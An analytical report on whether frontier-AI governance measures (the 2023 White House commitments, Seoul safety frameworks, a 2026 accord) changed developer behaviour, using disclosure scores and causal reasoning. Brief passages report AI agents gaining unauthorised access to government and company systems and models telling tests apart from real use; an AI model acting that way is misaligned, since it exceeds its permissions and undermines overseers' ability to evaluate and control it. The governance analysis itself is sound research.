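# Has governance aimed at frontier AI risk changed what developers and states do?

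## What would show that a promise or rule changed behaviour

Frontier-risk governance consists of promises, rules and state measures meant to prevent rare, very large harms from the most capable AI models, such as an epidemic started with a chatbot's help or an AI system that its operators can no longer control. Most of it dates from 2023 or later. In July 2023, seven companies gave the White House a set of voluntary commitments (public promises with no legal penalty for breaking them), and nine more signed over the following year, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out how a company will test its models for dangerous capabilities and respond if it finds them. The European Union and California have written some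 of these practices into law. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models by agreement with their developers, and the United States uses export controls to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Whether these measures have changed what companies and governments do is a separate question from whether they were a good idea. The question of changed behaviour also applies to present-harm regulation, meaning rules against damage that AI and data use already cause, such as biased hiring tools or the misuse of personal data.

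"Changed behaviour" can mean four things. A measure changes documents when it leads a company to publish or rewrite something, such as a developer's first safety framework. It changes routine practice when staff do their ordinary work differently, for instance when a team starts attacking every new model before release to find its weaknesses (red-teaming). It changes a costly decision when a company gives up money or time it wanted to keep, as when it holds back a finished model for three months while a competitor sells its own. It changes the risk itself when a catastrophe becomes less likely or less severe, perhaps because a would-be attacker can no longer get usable instructions for making a pathogen from any model on the market.

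Evidence that a company has published a safety framework doesn't show that its staff follow it, that it affects release decisions, or that it reduces risk. Engineers may never open the framework, or they may run every test in it and managers may release the model anyway. If a company withholds a model and a rival releases an equally capable one the same week, the company has given something up without reducing the risk. Published frameworks are by far the easiest evidence to observe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis with contributions from over 100 experts, lists 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. It adds that a framework's practical impact depends on how well and how fully the company carries it out. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action by a company that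 has changed nothing.

### The counterfactual

Suppose a company promises to red-team its models and then does so. The promise had an effect only if the company would otherwise have done less. What would have happened without the measure is the counterfactual. Write $Y_1$ for what the company does after making the promise, and $Y_0$ for what the same company would have done over the same months without it. The effect is

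$$Y_1 - Y_0$$

and only $Y_1$ ever happens. An analyst has to estimate $Y_0$ from something else, and in frontier AI there are at least five reasons why that is hard.

One difficulty is the small number of cases, since only a handful of companies train models at the frontier. Suppose three of six companies sign a promise, signing has no effect, and chance alone decides who signs. There are 20 ways to pick three companies out of six, so the signatories will still take the top three places on any ranking one time in 20. No ranking of six companies can be more lopsided than that, however large the true effect.

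The companies that already take the most care have the least to lose by promising to take care, so they can be expected to sign first. Wang and colleagues scored the signatories of the White House commitments on what they disclosed, and found that earlier signatories tended to score higher. That pattern would appear if the promise had worked and the early signatories had had longer to act on it, or if the promise had done nothing and the more careful companies had signed first.

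Developers also have commercial reasons to take safety measures. A company that guards its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) protects the public from whoever might steal them, but it also protects an asset that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make. Testing before release spares it embarrassment and lawsuits. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued more generally in September 2026 that AI companies already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's digest of the month. If he is right, $Y_0$ lies close to $Y_1$ and most promises add little. Even support for regulation can have a commercial side. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, warned that AI companies which seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules could appear to be "moat digging", that is,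 entrenching their own lead. Bengio and colleagues, however, write that many harms from AI fall on third parties, and that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. Commercial motives therefore explain the protection of weights much better than they explain delaying a release for months.

Several measures can also apply to a developer at once, which makes it hard to tell which one changed its behaviour. *AISN #77*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked it to, to allow time to assess the model's capabilities. OpenAI opened the model to the public on 9 July 2026. By then it had also signed the White House commitments and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI,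 and it had its own safety framework. If the government's request had stayed private, an outsider could have attributed the staged release to any of these three measures.

The last difficulty is secrecy. Developers know what went wrong in training and how their models did on internal tests, but Bengio and colleagues note that they keep much of this private, along with AI systems more capable than those they sell. Outsiders mostly see documents. Wang and colleagues scored companies using only what the companies themselves had published. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish anything, so a score of zero can mean either that a company did nothing or that it didn't publish what it did. When scores are compared over time, a promise or rule that makes companies publish more will therefore seem to have improved their conduct, even if nothing else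 changed.

### What a comparison group adds

Analysts can estimate $Y_0$ using a group that did not sign. Suppose researchers list the safety information a developer could disclose, then measure the share that each company discloses before and after a promise. The figures in this table are invented.

| Share of items disclosed (invented figures) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 40% | 60% | +20 points |
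| Non-signatories | 20% | 35% | +15 points |
| Gap between the groups | 20 points | 25 points | +5 points |

Someone who looks only at the signatories will credit the promise with 20 points. Someone who looks only at the later date will see a gap of 25 points and credit it with all of that. Both are wrong if disclosure was rising everywhere and the signatories were ahead from the start. The method that economists call difference-in-differences removes both errors by subtracting one change from the other:

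$$(60 - 40) - (35 - 20) = 5$$

The non-signatories' 15-point rise serves as an estimate of how much the signatories would have risen without the promise, which would have taken them to 55%. They reached 60%, so the estimated effect is 5 points, a quarter of the simple before-and-after estimate.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the promise, disclosure by the signatories would have risen by the same number of points as disclosure by the others. The two groups may start at different levels, so careful companies can sign first without biasing the estimate, but the estimate will be too high if those companies were also improving faster. If the signatories would have gained 20 points anyway, for example, the true effect is zero. If non-signatories copied the signatories, the estimate of 5 points is too low, because part of the non-signatories' 15-point gain is itself an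 effect of the promise.

The result also depends on whether the two groups are assumed to change by the same number of percentage points or in the same proportion. In the invented example, the non-signatories' disclosure grew by three quarters, from 20% to 35%. If the signatories would have grown in the same proportion without the promise, they would have reached 70%, so the promise seems to have reduced disclosure by 10 points. The four numbers don't show which assumption is right. Measurements from several earlier dates would help, because they would show whether the groups used to move together in points, in proportion, or not at all. The White House scores can't be used for these comparisons, because Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, using information up to a single date at the end of 2024.

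### When there is nobody to compare with

Frontier developers sell the same model in many countries, so a law in one place can change what a company does everywhere and leave no unaffected group for comparison. Local rules are easier to study because, for example, New York City's law on hiring algorithms does not bind employers in other cities. For frontier developers, the remaining option is to reconstruct a single case closely, which political scientists call process tracing.

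The first thing to check is the order of events, because it can rule out a claim. If a company was already red-teaming its models in the spring, a promise it made in the summer did not start the practice. But companies sometimes act early on a rule they expect, so the relevant date may be that of the draft or the private negotiation. The right order is not enough to show that a promise worked, since many changes that follow a promise have other causes.

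Documents that give a company's reasons can strengthen the evidence that a promise or rule changed its behaviour, depending on when they were written and for whom. An internal memo from before the decision is stronger evidence than a press statement from after it. Safety frameworks are useful evidence because they commit a company to a reason in advance. They define capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that should lead to stronger safeguards or a halt. In 2025, as Bengio and colleagues describe, several developers announced that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold, and they applied heightened safeguards as a precaution. The framework is a credible cause if the stated trigger matches one the company published before it built the model, but less credible if the company rewrote the threshold shortly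 before applying the safeguards.

Acts that require a company to sacrifice something are better evidence that a promise is guiding it than acts nearly every company performs. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the act would be if the promise were guiding the company than if it were not. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company guided by its promise publishes a safety framework with probability 95%, and a company that merely wants good publicity does so with probability 80%. An observer who started at even odds between the two should put the probability that the promise is guiding the company at only about 54% after seeing the framework. If the first kind of company would cancel a finished product on safety grounds with probability 30% and the second with probability 5%, an observer starting again from even odds should move to about 86% after seeing a cancellation.

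A costly act shows only that a company had some strong reason for it, so rival explanations have to be investigated separately. Fladgate reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns at the end of September 2026. That same month, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) had gained unauthorised access to government websites in Australia and the United States, and the heads of the leading companies had publicly endorsed a slowdown. The company's own framework could explain the cancellation, but so could fear of lawsuits, political pressure, or a product that customers could not have trusted. Each of these would leave different traces, such as a threshold that safety staff cite by name or a warning from the lawyers. Until someone finds such traces, the case is much stronger evidence that OpenAI made a costly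 decision than that a promise caused it.

### Why the absence of catastrophe proves so little

Frontier-risk governance is meant to make catastrophes rarer, but a few years without one are almost no evidence of whether it has. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year and that a new law halves it. The chance of three years without a catastrophe is 97.0% without the law and 98.5% with it, so seeing three such years tells an observer very little about whether the law works. At a steady 1% a year, it would take about 300 years to have a 95% chance of seeing even one catastrophe, and the underlying risk will not stay constant that long while capabilities are rising. Three years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence that the danger is low, because by the usual 95% standard they cannot rule out an annual chance as high as 63%.

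The natural substitute is to count smaller failures, which are more frequent, but the count depends on how hard people look. Fladgate cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which AI agents acted outside acceptable bounds. That number could grow because agents are behaving worse, because companies are running more of them, or because a new reporting rule is working and staff now record incidents they used to ignore. Laboratory tests of danger have a different weakness, since models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use and may behave differently in each. The effects of regulating present harms are easier to measure. A hiring tool that screens thousands of applicants produces thousands of outcomes, which researchers can compare within a year.

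### The verdict of the scientific assessments

Those who have surveyed the field most broadly do not claim that governance has had an effect. Bengio and colleagues considered the new legal requirements in the European Union, South Korea and California and judged it "too early to assess in detail" how they will affect risk management practices or risk outcomes. They call the effectiveness of safety frameworks uncertain because most are recent, public information is scarce, and no standardised external audits exist. They also list the extent to which companies are meeting their voluntary commitments as an open gap. Because so much evidence is missing, these assessments do not show that the measures failed.

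That assessment dates from February 2026, and a second body reached much the same conclusion five months later. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 scientists and other experts mandated by the UN General Assembly, found over 40 types of governance instrument in use and concluded that evidence of their real-world effectiveness "remains thin". According to the Panel, some instruments have no measurement tools, and the tools for others measure only inputs. The agreement between the two assessments is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and the Panel cites the earlier report when it calls existing instruments fragmented and insufficient. The Panel's inventory covered corporate, national and international measures of every sort, so the shortage of evidence it describes extends well beyond catastrophic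 risk. The Panel has named the evaluation of governance instruments as a possible subject for one of its briefs, and it will publish its next annual report in time for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027.

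## The 2023 White House commitments

Leading AI companies made their first major promises to a government in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple signed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

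The text of the commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is only a few pages long. In it the companies promised to:

- red-team their models, with their own staff and with outside experts, for dangers that include help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, bias, and a model's capacity to copy itself;
- share information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards;
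- protect unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal staff;
- offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who report flaws;
- develop watermarks or other means of recognising AI-generated sound and images;
- publish a report on each significant new model, covering its capabilities, limitations and safety tests;
- give priority to research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
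- build AI systems that help with problems such as climate change and the early detection of cancer.

Outsiders can check some of these promises, such as whether a company runs a bounty programme that covers its AI systems. Other promises have no clear test. For example, the companies committed "generally" to protecting children and advancing privacy. A company that already sold AI tools to hospitals could also claim to be helping fight cancer without doing anything new.

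The July promises that mentioned particular models were also narrow, covering only models more powerful overall than anything then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. A company that released a slightly weaker model the next month had not promised to red-team it. For the September signatories, the White House changed this threshold to the signatory's own most powerful model. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. President Trump later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments remained in place.

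Nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept their commitments. Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023), an Associated Press report from the day of the announcement, noted that the White House had not specified who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

### How researchers scored the signatories

In the most thorough check, Wang and three other academics broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worded as an excerpt from the White House text, and applied them to all 16 signatories. They searched each company's blog posts, technical papers, product policies and safety frameworks, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to 31 December 2024, rather than press reports or leaks, showed that it had met the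 indicator.

Two of the researchers scored all 480 pairs separately and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. That is well above the roughly 50% expected if they had awarded points at random, at the study's average rate. All four researchers discussed the remaining pairs, so roughly a quarter of the scores depended on a discussion about what a vague promise meant. When a company's conduct was mixed, the researchers gave it the point. Meta, for example, earned credit for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

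OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). The average was 53.3%, according to the results section of the published paper, and the averages reported there for each group of signatories support that figure. The published abstract gives 54%, and the abstracts of other versions give 52% or 53%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The results section gives this average as 22.9%, but it could not have been higher than 20.8%, because the other five companies each earned at most two of the three available points.

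### What the scores can and can't measure

The study does not show that the commitments changed what companies did, because it includes only signatories and has no baseline from before July 2023. Its automated search covered each company's actions since the beginning of 2023, so a practice that a company started that February could earn the same point as one it adopted because of the pledge.

How well disclosure reflects conduct varies greatly between commitments. A company has good security reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights, so a zero for weight security is weak evidence that the weights are unprotected. Some of the eleven companies with zeros also do little model development of their own. Wang and colleagues accept that describing security measures in full could weaken them, but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could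 probably disclose more.

A reward for reporting flaws only works if outsiders know about it, so a company with no visible bounty for its AI systems probably has no effective one. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on bounties, and the average score was 34.4%. Salesforce had claimed credit for its bug bounty programme but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. These scores, on a fairly inexpensive commitment, are the study's best evidence of broken promises.

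High scores can also be misleading. The companies averaged 92.2% on watermarking, largely because those without audio or image models got the points automatically. The eight companies that made such models averaged 83.9%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but, as Wang and colleagues remark, the market rewards them for doing so. Companies scored much lower on acts with less commercial appeal. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed for every risk named in the pledge. They were also the only two with agreements to share non-public information with the government, which they did by giving the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) direct access to their models.

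The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI. They averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten. Membership helped with one indicator, on taking part in a forum that shares information about risks, but that indicator was worth only one of 30 points and explains very little of the 34-percentage-point gap. A simpler explanation, which has little to do with the pledge, is that the members are large companies that build the most advanced models and have the staff to write about them.

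That division also accounts for most of the apparent advantage of signing early. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September ones 44.6%. Six of the seven July signatories belonged to the Forum by the end of 2024. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, which is below the September average. One company isn't enough to prove it, but Inflection's score is consistent with the view that the kind of company mattered more than when it signed. Because both groups had had more than 15 months to publish something, Wang and colleagues similarly suspect that the July signatories' existing business practices were closer to the commitments.

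The pledge may have helped create the Frontier Model Forum. The companies promised to establish or join a body for sharing safety practices, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum that same month. If they did so because of the White House, the pledge produced a lasting institution. But they might have been planning an industry association anyway, and the timing fits both explanations.

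Wang and colleagues defend judging companies by what they disclose. The companies made these promises in public and say they support transparency. The pledge also aimed to earn public trust, which is hard to do if the public can't see what was done. Relying only on a company's own publications is also fair in one respect, since each company controls its score by deciding what to publish. This is a good reason to hold companies responsible for the gaps, but a disclosure score still doesn't measure what their staff do. The researchers seem to recognise this, because they recommend that signatories of future pledges report within about six months on what they did, so that outsiders can tell whether it differs from what the companies would have done anyway.

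Wang and colleagues describe an earlier enquiry by Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review*, who contacted the seven original signatories directly a year after the pledge. All but Inflection answered. She found evidence of progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, and less on information sharing and public reporting. Her method could pick up unpublished work, but it relied on what the companies chose to tell her.

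### Did openness rise after the pledge?

A single snapshot can't show a trend. The closest thing to a time series is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other products are built) on 100 indicators of what they disclose. Wang and colleagues modelled their rubric on it, and two of them also work on the index, so the index is not a fully independent check.

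| Edition | Companies | Average score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers' search of public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Companies' own reports to the index |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Reports from seven companies, researchers' search for six |

Openness on this measure rose in the first year after the pledge and then fell most of the way back. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), appeared three months after the July signing, so again there is no figure from before the pledge. In that edition, companies earned on average 62% of the points for describing their models' capabilities but only 24% of those for describing risks.

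*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports improvement in every domain it covered, but the rise to 58 is weaker evidence for the pledge than it appears, because the researchers had changed their method. In 2023 they looked for public documents themselves, whereas in 2024 they asked each company to submit a report, which could earn points for previously unpublished facts. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, attribute much of the rise to this change. Companies revealed something new on an average of 16.6 indicators, and for three of them the new material made up about half of their points. They were answering specific questions for a published ranking, and the White House pledge included neither.

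The later fall in the average score also needs careful interpretation, because the index changed. The researchers wrote new indicators for the 2025 edition and, according to the index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several of them harder to meet. They also added companies, including xAI and Midjourney, which shared the lowest score of 14. These changes would lower the average even if no company had become more secretive. But Wan and colleagues did find some cases where a company no longer disclosed a fact it had once disclosed. They list six companies that lost points between 2024 and 2025. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six points each, which the harder test might explain. OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and the French developer Mistral 37.

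Only six companies appear in all three editions of the index, and five of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) signed the White House pledge in July 2023. The sixth, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs, never signed, and its score rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025. Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second among the six in 2023 to last and second to last in 2025. This is roughly the best comparison of signatories and non-signatories available from the index, and it provides no evidence that signing raised scores. However, it includes only one non-signatory, which started low and had the most room to improve.

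The 2025 scores across the wider field show no clearer link between signing and ranking. IBM, a signatory, scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, but the next two companies, Writer and AI21, had not signed. The bottom three (Mistral, Midjourney and xAI) hadn't signed either, and the five signatories that belong to the Frontier Model Forum were in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five want to avoid a bad ranking but have little reason to seek a very good one.

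The index is also an imprecise measure of whether companies kept this particular pledge. Only 14 of its 100 indicators in 2025 cover capabilities, risks and the safeguards built into a model. Many of the others cover training data, computing power, energy and customers, about which the signatories had promised nothing. Companies still tend to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks, although usually without enough detail for anyone else to repeat them. The total score could therefore have fallen even if companies kept their promise to report on safety tests. The series does show, however, that the pledge did not begin a steady move towards openness.

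### A voluntary programme with a comparison group

Researchers have been able to test voluntary programmes properly in older industries, as Andrew King and Michael Lenox did for chemicals in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). After gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the American chemical industry's main trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Its members committed to following codes of practice on pollution and safety, but the association set no explicit penalties for breaking them.

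King and Lenox had two advantages that researchers studying the White House pledge lack. Federal law required plants to report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners belonged to the programme, so the same data covered members and non-members. The reports also went back to 1987, before the programme was under way in the United States. King and Lenox followed the industry until 1996, adjusting each plant's emissions for its size and line of business. They found no evidence that membership sped up improvement, and members improved more slowly than non-members.

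The result can't be used as an estimate for AI. King and Lenox compared thousands of plants, but only 16 companies signed the White House commitments. The amount of a toxic chemical is also far easier to measure than the quality of a red-teaming exercise. Selection may well have worked in opposite directions, because heavier polluters were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, whereas the more careful AI companies probably signed first. And a promise made at the White House by a few famous companies attracts more attention than a trade association's code, so fear of embarrassment could partly substitute for a penalty. The study is still a good reason not to assume that a voluntary programme has a positive effect merely because its members are improving. It also shows how much it helps analysts when a law requires everyone to report the same thing.

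### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. All of the companies except xAI had also signed the voluntary 2023 commitments under the previous president.

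The accord is one page long and has four layers, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out:

- Each company monitors its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks whether these controls work and sees that problems are fixed.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
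- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and is responsible for seeing that the company acts on them.

This fills part of a gap in the 2023 commitments, whose signatories promised to let outside experts test models but not to let anyone examine whether their own safety arrangements worked. An auditor with access to internal records could check whether staff run the tests that a published document describes, which Wang and colleagues could not do. A board committee that received a critical report would also find it harder to claim ignorance later.

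How much the audits reveal will depend on details the accord leaves open. Business Standard notes that it neither establishes a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. If each company chooses its own auditor and standard, clean reports from two companies may not be comparable. The reports go to the company's board, and published accounts of the terms mention no duty to share them with the public or the government, so directors might know whether the company was keeping its word while outsiders learned little. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop common standards, and the text allows for its measures to become law later.

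Enforcement of Trump's "super intelligence" accord is as weak as it was for the 2023 commitments. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. He was also considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, which could become the monitor that the 2023 commitments never had, but he did not name any members or explain how it would work.

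By 7 October 2026 the signatories had had eight days to act on the accord, too short a time to judge whether it has changed their conduct. Even if they appoint auditors within the next few months, the accord may not be the reason. OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, so they had reason to tighten their controls regardless of the accord.

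Researchers, however, have a chance to collect better evidence this time. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Because both companies signed in 2023 and belong to the Frontier Model Forum, they are a more suitable comparison group than any available for the earlier pledge. Two companies make a very small group, and they may copy the signatories. But if researchers establish now which of the eight companies already have an outside safety auditor and an independent board committee, they will at least have the baseline that nobody recorded in July 2023.

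## The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks that followed

At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, 16 developers each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The deadline for a public document makes these promises easier to check than the White House commitments, which nine of the 16 had already signed. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, Mistral in France, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, Zhipu in China, and Elon Musk's xAI.

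An online archive of AI policy documents holds the full text, as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In it the companies promised to:

- set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how they chose them;
- assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, and how close it is to doing so;
- describe the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds;
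- set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and carry on developing or deploying it only if the remaining risk would stay below;
- "in the extreme", not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards can keep the risk below the threshold;
- publish how they are carrying all this out, unless that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit;
- announce changes in their approach publicly, with reasons.

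Under the Seoul commitments, each company chooses its own thresholds, runs its own tests and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The text includes no penalties and no role for an inspector. A company could comply by setting a threshold so high that none of its models would reach it. One sentence near the end limits this freedom a little by requiring that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

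### How the if-then rule works

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, after developing it with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) credits Holden Karnofsky with describing the general form as an "if-then commitment": if a model has capability X, the company must have risk mitigations Y in place. Karnofsky argued that people who disagree about whether AI is about to become dangerous can still agree on a rule like this. A company bears most of the burden only when one of its models reaches the threshold, so years can pass before anyone learns whether the company will obey its own rule.

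To write a framework, a company starts with a threat, such as criminals using a model to break into a bank's network, and works out which abilities the criminals would need from the model. It then sets a threshold for those abilities, chooses tests to measure them and decides when to run the tests. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, quoted in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), had two triggers for a full assessment. One was a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods). The other was six months' worth of progress in techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

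The last step is to specify the safeguards. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, describe the ideal rule as a pair of measurable thresholds, one for danger and one for protection. Write $R$ for the measured danger, $C$ for the measured strength of the safeguards, and $r^*$ and $c^*$ for the two thresholds. The rule is

$$R \geq r^* \;\Rightarrow\; C \geq c^*$$

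and the company should pause if it can't reach $c^*$. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company sets $r^*$ at success in 50% of simulated break-ins and $c^*$ at filters that stop 99% of attempts by hired attackers. A model that succeeds in 60% of break-ins, behind filters that stop 95% of attempts, has to wait until the company improves the filters.

Real frameworks rarely look like this. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often describe their thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without attaching a measurable condition. Companies also tend to promise future safeguards instead of specifying them in advance, and most use phrases such as "may consider" about serious steps like pausing development. Some frameworks contain exceptions that depend on what competitors do. Since April 2025, for instance, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to adjust its safeguards if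 another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection.

### What the dates show

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of the frameworks and recorded when each first appeared. By then four more companies had joined the original 16: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA.

| Period | First framework |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic (19 September 2023), OpenAI (18 December 2023), Google DeepMind (17 May 2024) |
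| In the six weeks after it | Naver (17 June 2024), Magic (2 July 2024) |
| In the week before the Paris summit, or during it | Meta (3 February 2025), G42 (6 February), Microsoft (8 February), Amazon (9 February), xAI (10 February, marked as a draft), Cohere (11 February) |
| After the Paris summit | NVIDIA (17 February 2025) |
| No framework for severe risks | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

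The pledge can't have caused the first two frameworks, which were five and eight months old when the companies met in Seoul. Google DeepMind may have been acting early on the pledge, since its framework came out four days before the summit, when Google presumably knew what it was about to sign. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) counts all three as earlier than the commitments, and the UK government asked for new frameworks only from companies that had not already published one.

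It is also doubtful that the pledge explains Magic's policy. Magic, a small American developer of coding models, was not among the 16 signatories in May, and AGORA's September 2024 copy of the list still did not include it, more than two months after the company published its policy. That leaves eight frameworks that the pledge could plausibly explain.

Seven of these eight appeared between 3 and 17 February 2025. If the companies had picked their dates at random from the nine months after Seoul, each would have had about a one in 18 chance of publishing in those 15 days. The deadline almost certainly determined when they published. This is unusually clear evidence that a pledge with no penalties had an effect, although only on documents.

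It is less certain whether the companies would have published anyway. A company with a framework ready in November might have held it back for the summit, in which case the deadline delayed publication. For others, the pledge may have brought publication forward by about a year, because they might otherwise have waited until the European Union and California began to require frameworks from the largest developers. But these laws are an unreliable guide to what would have happened without the pledge because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the voluntary frameworks informed the legislation.

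Zhang and colleagues count eight of the 20 signatories, including all three from China, that have not kept the promise at all. Stelling and colleagues list only six in a March 2026 version of their study, leaving out IBM and Samsung. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM has summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Neither is what the companies promised in Seoul, so eight is the better figure. It appears not to have fallen since, as Zhu still counted 12 developers with a framework in September 2026, 19 months after the deadline.

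The companies that complied were mostly the ones with the most to publish. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, have a framework, compared with six of the other 14 signatories. The Forum's members also did best on the White House commitments. Nationality seems to matter as well. Two of the Chinese signatories, 01.AI and MiniMax, were late additions. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported new Chinese names on the list three days before the Paris summit. Joining late explains why the two companies missed the deadline, but not why they have published nothing since. Zhipu had the full nine months and has no framework either. Neither do Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed, so signing made no visible difference among Chinese developers.

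In December 2024, Alibaba, DeepSeek and 15 other Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge to assess the safety of their models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, which found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations. Some of the others may have run tests in private. DeepSeek reportedly evaluated its models for self-replication and cyberattack abilities without publishing the results.

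### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and five colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them and sets limits, how it reduces them, and who is responsible for the decisions. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (the framework doesn't mention it) to 100%, and gave a firm promise a higher score than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the groups and another did the fourth, then two more reviewed all 780 scores.

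Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest, with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues call the benchmark aspirational and concede that low scores may be natural in a field so much younger than aviation. A score of 18% therefore doesn't mean that a company takes 18% of the precautions it should.

Comparing the companies with each other avoids part of this problem. A company that adopted the best provision from any of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median. The gap is widest for governance, where the best existing provisions would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic documented a position resembling a chief risk officer, though both are common in banking. On risk analysis, even the best provisions combined would score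 only 28%, which may mean the industry does not yet know how to do it well.

The 51% probably overstates somewhat what is achievable. Scoring involved judgment, and taking the highest of 12 scores on each criterion tends to select those where the researchers were generous. Even so, the gap is large enough that a company would find it hard to argue that a more specific framework is impossible.

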